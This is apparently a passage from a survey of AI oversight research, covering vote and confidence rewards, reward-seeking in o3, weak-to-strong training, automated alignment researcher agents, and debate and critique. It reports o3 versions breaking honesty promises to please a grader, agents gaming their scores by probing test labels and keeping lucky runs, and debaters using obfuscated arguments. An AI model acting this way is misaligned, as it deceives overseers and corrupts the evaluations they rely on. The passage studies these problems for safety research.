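Partial credit causes another difficulty. If nine of ten equally weighted criteria are easy, an answer that fails at the main task still gets 0.9. If all the answers in a group get 0.9, GRPO has nothing to learn from. *CompoWorld* (2026) ran into this problem when training agents on tasks that involved several software services. After fine-tuning on examples, the agents already met most of the easy criteria but still had trouble completing whole tasks. With more weight on completion, the average reward rose from about 0.66 early in training to 0.79. Scores on eight separate benchmarks improved by only 1.2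 points on average, and one fell slightly.

### Rewards from votes and confidence

Other methods use no reference, rubric or outside judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that reward a model for being certain or for agreeing with its other answers. In the voting version, the model answers a question many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct.

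This can work because correct answers tend to agree while wrong ones differ, as with ImageNet's voters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME was 77.9 percent for single answers but 86.7 percent for the vote, so the vote would have been a useful source of rewards for that model. But suppose that, of 16 answers to a question, five are 42, which is correct, eight are 36, and the other three all differ. The vote picks 36, so the eight answers of 36 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives each wrong answer of 36 an advantage of +1 and each correct answer −1. After many such updates, the model would answer 36 nearly every time.

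Confidence rewards have the same fault. Entropy, one measure of uncertainty, is 0.67 for a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and falls to 0.33 when the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. A reward for low entropy rises equally whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. Practice on one question may help with others, but the mistakes that the model makes most of the time remain, as in the self-rewarding loop. Random rewards can also raise scores, so a higher score after training on votes is weak evidence that the votes were informative.

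When questions have no correct answer, the direction of training can depend on chance. In a small experiment, Zhong (2026, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions that were mostly about itself and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong repeated the training 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, some praised the Communist Party, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One model learned to say that its answer was "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks.

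### Models that set their own tasks

Answer checks require questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write its own questions. The model proposed short programs with inputs, and a computer ran each program to find the output, so every question had a correct answer without human work. The same model then had to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples of inputs and outputs.

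The model earned a reward for each puzzle it solved correctly. For each puzzle it proposed, it earned 1 minus its success rate at solving that puzzle, or nothing if it never succeeded. Proposing a puzzle that it solved once in eight tries therefore earned 0.875, while proposing one that it always solved earned nothing. This kept the puzzles near the limit of its ability, as playing against itself had done for AlphaGo Zero. The trained model did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as similar models trained on thousands of questions selected by people.

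The interpreter that ran the programs determined the correct answers to these puzzles, just as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. It could not ensure that the puzzles were worthwhile, since a model can make a puzzle harder simply by adding tedious arithmetic. Yang and colleagues stress that self-written tasks help only if they remain varied, solvable and relevant to what people want the model to do.

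### The argument for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed extending this kind of learning to real-world tasks. They argue that developers have already used much of the best human-written text, and that such text cannot contain discoveries no one has made yet. They therefore want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. For example, a health agent's reward might be based on a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a tutoring agent's on exam results.

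Silver and Sutton object to rewards in which a person judges a plan before seeing its consequences, because the agent then can't learn ideas that the person undervalues, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. They accept human opinion when it is part of the outcome, as when someone who has eaten a cake reports whether it tasted good.

The argument is strongest where outcomes arrive quickly, cost little and measure what people care about. Games and many programming tasks meet these conditions, but much important work does not. If better medical advice raised a patient's chance of recovery from 50 to 52 percent, a conventional trial would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. A program can simulate that many games in minutes. Even for software engineering, Guo and colleagues found in early 2025 that tests took too long for them to use reinforcement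 learning on a large scale.

Other decisions happen only once, so a government that adopts a new constitution never sees how a different one would have worked. An essay or a piece of moral advice may have no outcome to measure, and Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which they had no reliable reward.

Even a measurable outcome may be a poor substitute for the goal. Some drugs lower the resting heart rate but leave the patient tired and dizzy, so an agent rewarded for a lower heart rate could recommend them to people who do not need them. People must still decide which outcomes matter and notice when an agent improves the number but not the patient's health. Learning from experience lets an agent surpass its supervisors at reaching a measured goal, but it does not give the supervisors a new way to tell whether they chose the right measure.

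### Models that learn to please their grader

A check can show that an answer is right, but not why the model gave it. One model might solve a programming task because the user wants it solved, and another because it expects a grader to reward the solution. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two models behave alike, so training doesn't favor the first over the second.

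Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. A program that learns to spin a racing boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, although it has no concept of a reward. If a model decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

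In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

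The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the late version's reasoning often gave the grader's preference as the basis for its choice. In 14 further coding tests, the grader's preferences on matters such as quotation marks conflicted with those of users or developers. The models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, though the size of the increase varied by test. Their behaviour changed little when the conflict was between parties other than the grader, so they had not simply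 become more responsive to everyone's preferences. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

One explanation is that a habit useful in every task gets more practice than one useful in a single task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 1,000 of them, but working out what the grader will reward may help in all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 100 updates, while the general habit still gets 10,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as a reason training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere. *Physics of RL* shows in a simple mathematical model that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at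 first.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If so, training on a million environments would encourage reward-seeking even if every check were perfect.

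The evidence that this happens in practice is still limited. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, on fewer kinds of task, so this result is compatible with both the prediction and a cause specific to o3's training. Outside researchers can't test for such a cause without access to the saved versions of o3.

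## Training a strong model on weak labels or none (2023–2026)

An answer check, a proof checker or a rubric helps only where somebody can write down what a good answer contains. For other work, people may have to train systems that understand the task better than the labellers do, using labels that are often wrong. Since 2023, researchers have studied this problem by training a large model on labels from a much smaller one. The large model usually outperforms the small one, and one method that uses no labels matches training on correct labels. But researchers have relied on known answers to develop and check these methods, and people supervising a superhuman system would not have those answers.

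### A small model in the role of a person

Suppose an AI assistant writes a million lines of complicated code. Its users could not reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what they asked. This is the example in Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. No such assistant existed at the time, so the team, at OpenAI, set up an analogy with the models it had. A small model stood in for the person and a large one for the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

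1. Fine-tune the small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label a new set of examples.
2. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, called the ceiling, is an estimate of how well the student could do the task.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

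PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 85 percent, the PGR is 15 / 25 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

Unlike Noisy Student's networks, Burns and colleagues' student models had already learned to predict text, and they were trained on the task with only the teacher's labels.

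### Results by task

The models were versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The table shows the PGR from ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's labels.

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
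| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 0.4 for some teachers close to the student in size | falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | little change |

The students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of sizes, but they did worst at predicting preferences, which is the reward model's job in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not train a policy against them, so reward hacking could make the results worse.

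The team found a way to improve the result on each task, but none that worked on all three. In chess, adding two models of intermediate size helped. Each learned from the previous model's labels and then labelled examples for the next. The same procedure helped only slightly on language questions and not at all with reward models. For reward models, first training the student on the text of all the answers in the comparison data, without labels showing which ones people had preferred, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

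### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With unlimited examples, a student trained on a teacher's labels should eventually reproduce them exactly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the teacher was much smaller than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

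Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. Northcutt and colleagues had found the opposite with ImageNet. The difference may come from how the models were trained. Unlike most ImageNet classifiers, the language models had already learned a great deal before training on the labels, and they saw far fewer labels, only a few times each.

To discourage copying, the team added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Suppose the student's answer is "true" and the teacher's label is "false". The ordinary loss is lowest when the student gives "true" a probability of 0. If the student's own answer counts as a second label with three quarters of the weight, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.75, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the added term raised the median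 PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

Like other rewards for confidence, this term strengthens wrong answers as well as right ones. On yes-or-no questions, it can raise accuracy only if the student is right in most of the cases where it keeps its own answer over its teacher's. That is likely when the student is far more capable than the teacher. When the two were close in size, the extra term helped little or did harm.

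### What pretraining contributes

The usual explanation for these gains is that the student already has an internal representation of the task from pretraining, so the teacher's labels only need to indicate which of its many representations to use. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72 percent of the time on the pretrained student and 78 percent after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, so fine-tuning had made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations even though the weak labels contained many errors. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent.

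If this explanation is right, a student with too little pretraining should gain nothing. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two open models, using 154 versions of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B saved at different points in pretraining. The teachers, models with about 1 billion parameters, labelled which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Later ones did, and their advantage then levelled off.

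Yao and colleagues also model both effects mathematically, treating learning a task as finding one direction in a space with d dimensions. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. They show that for difficult tasks, training from such a start fails even with correct labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. Pretraining gives the student a better start. Training on the weak labels then moves it toward the right direction until the teacher's systematic errors prevent further progress, which would explain why the advantage levels off.

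Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the search from the full d-dimensional space to a much smaller s-dimensional one, but has not found the direction itself. They prove for a simple two-layer network that the number of weak labels needed then grows roughly as s^1.5, however large d is. If s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 labels, whether the full space has 10,000 dimensions or a million. Weak labels can therefore help the student find a concept that it has not already isolated. But the proof assumes that the smaller space contains the right direction, and weak labels can't correct pretraining that has left it out.

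### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A weak teacher is still right some of the time, so another approach is to train only on its more reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations the probability that its answer is correct. The network learned this from questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. It then scored the teacher's answers to questions from other tests, and the student trained on the highest-scoring answers.

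The table shows accuracy in percent for students from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The last three columns use equal numbers of training examples.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
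| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On general knowledge, trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones. With Qwen3 as the teacher, about 98 percent of the labels the filter kept were right. In chess, Qwen3 14B did better with the filter than with correct labels, mainly because of which puzzles the filter kept. Replacing the teacher's moves on those puzzles with the official solutions lowered accuracy only from 44.1 to 43.6 percent. That drop may have come from flaws in the solutions, since the chess program Stockfish often rated the teacher's move higher where the two differed.

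The first row also shows a weakness of PGR, which can be high when a student does much better than its teacher, even if the teacher's labels contributed little. With random weak labels, OLMo 2 13B has a PGR of (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83, but the student's score before any training already corresponds to a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, training on random weak labels yields only 12 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 96 percent for trusted ones.

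The filter needs correct labels from a related task. It worked well when the new questions had the same format as the labeled ones, and less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. People who want to use it on work they cannot judge would therefore need similar but easier work that they can judge.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), Li and Cai prove that some correct labels are necessary, at least for students that learn linearly. Suppose the student cannot represent one component of the teacher's predictions and so leaves it out. The student will be more accurate than its teacher if that component was a mistake, and less accurate if it was correct. In their worked example, the student's mean squared error is 8.25 compared with the teacher's 11.25 in the first case, and 4.25 compared with 3.25 in the second. The questions and both sets of predictions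 are the same in the two cases, and only the correct answers differ, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the teacher is helping. A limited number of correct labels can, and the number needed to choose among several teachers does not depend on how complex the student's representation is.

### Which stages of training survive unreliable supervision

Developers usually train an assistant first to imitate demonstrations and then on comparisons between answers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how each stage is affected when the supervisor makes many mistakes. Small models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for larger models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were solving mathematics problems, writing database queries and following instructions safely.

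The larger models trained to imitate faulty demonstrations outperformed the teachers that had produced them, but fell well short of models trained on correct demonstrations. The second stage, which used DPO on unreliable comparisons, improved the models little or not at all and sometimes made them worse. DPO did help when the comparisons were correct, even for models that had learned from faulty demonstrations, so the unreliable comparisons were the main cause of the failure.

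Ye and colleagues trace the problem to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured for reward models. With a weak drift penalty, the model learns to exploit the supervisor's errors. A strong penalty prevents this but keeps the model close to its starting point, with all the mistakes it learned from the demonstrations.

They propose using the same comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead:

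1. Train a model on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative to each one.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor which of the two is better, and replace the demonstration if the supervisor prefers the alternative.
4. Train a new model on the revised set, and repeat.

This gave better results than DPO on all three kinds of task, and also in a test where people working under time limits wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model. With this method, a wrong comparison puts one bad example into a large dataset, and imitation can average out scattered mistakes, whereas in preference training the model can exploit any supervisor error.

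### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher. They had a pretrained model label its own training examples by searching for a set of labels that fit together. The score of a set is

score = α × Σ ln P(label | example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. It could also be high if every label were "true", so the second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true.

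Suppose there are two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The second is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests, and the reverse. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, a single idea explains all four. If the model can then predict each label with a probability of 0.9, the logarithms of the probabilities sum to −0.42. Labels that favour honesty and cheating are also free of contradictions, but no single idea explains them. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.3, the sum is −4.82.

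Labels that favour lying and cheating would also follow a single idea. Snorkel resolved a similar ambiguity by assuming that its labelling functions were better than chance. Here, the model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes labels that favour harmless answers more probable than the reverse.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

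1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
3. If this causes a contradiction, choose the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change only with a certain probability, which is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape from sets of labels that no single change would improve.

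The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Reference labels | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
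| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The reference labels were correct answers, except in the third row, where each came from one crowd worker and the model was scored against the majority vote of four people. In that row, the model predicted majority opinion better than it would have after learning from individual votes, which does not show that it judged better than people. The blog posts are a clearer case of superhuman ability, because the true answers came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves and people chose correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

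The type of error mattered as well as the number. Models learned less when the researchers used labels with the same number of mistakes scattered at random. The model's own mistakes presumably fit what it had already learned about the task, so training on them disrupted that knowledge less.

In a larger test, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on these labels produced an assistant about as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, so the test doesn't show that people would have liked the two assistants equally well.

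### Why it works, and what it cannot find

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the supervision comes from when there are no labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the probability the model gives to all of them together, which also measures how briefly the set can be described. If the model gives each of 100 yes-or-no labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones, a program can store the whole set in about 15 bits, compared with 100 for random labels. Searching for coherent labels therefore means searching for a simple rule, and the pretrained model determines what counts as simple.

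Qiu and colleagues prove a lower limit on worst-case accuracy for training that combines some correct labels with a preference for simple rules. The limit is highest when the model's prior is closest to the process that produced the true answers, which is a reason to use a pretrained model. They stress that a better worst-case guarantee does not make a method the best in practice. They still treat the claim that coherence alone can replace the correct labels as a conjecture.

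The method therefore can't find a concept that is no more natural to the model than many others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's labels matched theirs no more often than chance.

People often have wishes that nobody could infer from general ideas of quality. A taste for sun poems is a harmless example, but a hospital may also want its assistant to follow local rules about referrals. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, as in Constitutional AI, and let the model label which answers follow them. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

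### Nine Claude agents on the same problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents invent better weak-to-strong methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had got their worst results.

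Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea, ran its own experiments, and shared code and findings with the others. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000. When the agents started without separate ideas, most soon settled on the same few approaches, and they reached almost three times the human result instead of four times.

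One of their methods, which scored 0.93, first looked for a pattern in the student's activations that reversed when the two answers swapped places, as a real preference should. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this pattern, then adjusted the student's parameters to make its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the answers. This resembles the search for consistent labels in Unsupervised Elicitation.

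The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to recognise which model had written a program, since some models wrote more correct programs than others.
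- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. If there are 1,000 test questions, and the teacher gets 60 percent right and the ceiling model 80 percent, one more correct prediction raises the PGR by 0.005.
- Some trained the same method with many random starting values and kept the luckiest run.

The researchers had not predicted any of this. They disqualified the cheating they found and used only the chat task for the search because it was harder to cheat on.

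They then tried two of the leading methods on tasks not used in the search, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, still about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, where it relied on judgments that the student could not make well.

Finally, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and data. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78, so the failure is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers attribute the failure to how they asked Sonnet 4 for its own preferences, which gave only a weak signal for correcting the labels.

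The agents never had direct access to the correct labels, but a server used those labels to compute the PGR of everything they submitted. They could submit as often as they liked, and they used the scores to choose their next experiments. Choosing among many attempts inflates the best score even without deliberate cheating. The best of 100 equally good training runs will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. The transfer to mathematics is good evidence that the best method's success was not just luck. But the search itself learned from verifiable rewards that depended on the correct labels, so nobody could run it directly on a task where people do not know the answers.

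### From small models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their analogy may make the problem look too easy. The first is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because it will have been trained on so much human writing. By contrast, a large model has had less reason to learn how a particular small model makes mistakes. Suppose human labels are right 90 percent of the time, and the errors come from misunderstandings that the model can predict. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 each time, its average loss is 0.33. If it predicts the human labels instead, the loss can fall nearly to zero. Training would then favour a model that repeats human mistakes, even when it could give the true answer.

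Methods without labels avoid this pressure but face a similar ambiguity. "What an educated person would say" may be as simple and coherent an idea as "what is true", and the two give the same labels wherever educated people are right. In the misconceptions test, models trained on their own labels mostly rejected the popular errors, which is encouraging. But many writers have already corrected those errors, so the corrections could have been in the models' training data.

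A second reason for caution is that the tasks may have been easy for the students because people had discussed similar questions in the pretraining text. Knowledge that no person has could be harder to bring out. As a partial test, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, the network from 2012, label photographs for a student pretrained on images without any labels. The student still clearly outperformed AlexNet, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on having seen human answers beforehand. But people know what the photographs show, so the test didn't cover knowledge that no person has.

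Another difference is that Burns and colleagues had correct labels. They checked their results against these labels many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside for the final tests. People supervising a superhuman system would have to develop a method on tasks they can check and then rely on it for tasks they can't. The automated researchers' two transferred methods show the risk. On code, one recovered about half of the gap and the other made the student worse, and the researchers could tell which method worked only because they had the answers.

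Better labels would also narrow the gap. Burns and colleagues see their approach as a complement to methods such as debate, in which the strong model helps the supervisor judge its work.

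## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge (2018–2026)

Debate and critique try to make labels more reliable by having strong models help a weaker judge find mistakes, whereas weak-to-strong training tries to train a good student on unreliable labels. In debate, two models argue before the judge, who may be a person or another model. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's work. Researchers usually compare these methods with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate has improved judgments in several experiments and reduced reward hacking in one, but models trained to win debates also learn to fool the judge.

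### Why a flaw can be easier to judge than the whole

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which ranks tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one. They can't judge a very long proof unaided, though they may see a mistake once somebody points it out. The alleged mistake may not be real, so somebody else must be able to answer the criticism, and that answer can be challenged in turn.

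In the simplest version of debate, two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Debate is zero-sum, so the models can train by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a developer can use a model's answers without running the debate.

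Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, but that is enough if each model always makes its best available reply. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's move can still see who wins after two professionals play out the game.

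The method depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question and judge.

### What a limited judge can settle in theory

They also asked how far debate could go in an ideal case, using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If one model proposes a solution and the program checks it, they can also answer the questions in NP, a class that includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second model argues against the first, the program can decide whether some proposal survives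 every possible objection, and each further round adds another layer of reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length and both models play perfectly, the program can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can replace a long calculation. There are six primes below 16, but suppose a model claims there are seven. Its opponent challenges the total, so the model must give a count for each half of the range. It claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The second half contains only two, so the opponent challenges that count. The model then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent challenges the second count, and the model claims that one prime is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or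 15. After a fourth challenge, the model must name either 14 or 15 as the prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and test whether that one number is prime. Four challenges are enough for 16 numbers, and 40 are enough for about a trillion.

This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Their one experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. It identified handwritten digits 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one chosen in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The true digit won 88.9 percent of the time, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. Unlike language models,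 which can invent quotations, the players couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

Irving and colleagues expected people to be less reliable judges. A person may reject a sound argument because its conclusion contradicts something they already believe, or may not understand its concepts. Many conclusions also depend on combining several pieces of weak evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument at a time.

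### Arguments too tangled to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both judges and debaters, on physics questions among others. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous claim and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this, their rules for models let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to the later argument. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few false steps that neither side can locate.

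Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show is not prime, although nobody had found its factors. A dishonest debater could say that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Dividing the range further, as in the count of primes, doesn't help, because the honest debater never knows which half to challenge. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. In their physics debates, however, they saw no reliable way to tell dishonest arguments of this kind from honest ones.

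Spot checks rarely expose such an argument. If one of its 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. A judge who rejected every argument that contains some doubt would also reject honest ones. In the experiments, two honest arguments each had about 30 steps written out, and those steps covered less than half of the argument. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 necessary steps, and the doubts are independent, the judge can be only 74 percent sure of the conclusion. At 96 percent per step, the figure is 29 percent.

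*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the error. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither model can find an error, the estimator wins. In the factoring example, the estimator could give each step a probability of 50 percent. To show that either estimate is wrong, the dishonest prover would have to know where the factors are.

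Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover. However, some true arguments also lose. If 100 independent steps must all hold, an estimator who lowers each step's probability from 100 to 99 percent lowers the conclusion's probability to 37 percent. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with a stable argument, one that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not overturn. For a computer program, a stable argument might be a set of tests that together still make a good case when each one is open to some doubt. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

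The proof still assumes that the human answers the small questions at the end of the debate correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single model, much as in consultancy, and sometimes gets even these small questions wrong. In one example, an organiser looks for clashes in a conference schedule by checking requirements at random. If one requirement in ten is violated, 20 checks find no violation 12 percent of the time. If the organiser also wrongly sees a clash in 1 percent of checks, a good schedule passes all 20 only 82 percent of the time. Increasing the number of checks to 44 lowers the bad schedule's chance of passing to 1 percent, but also lowers the good schedule's chance to 64 percent. Zhang and colleagues work out when enough small checks can keep both kinds of error within set limits.

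### Critiques for people, and texts the judge cannot see

The simplest practical version of these ideas has a model write a critique for a human evaluator. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. They also produced work that was harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller models at finding flaws in their own output. The researchers found signs that even large models could detect problems that their critiques left out.

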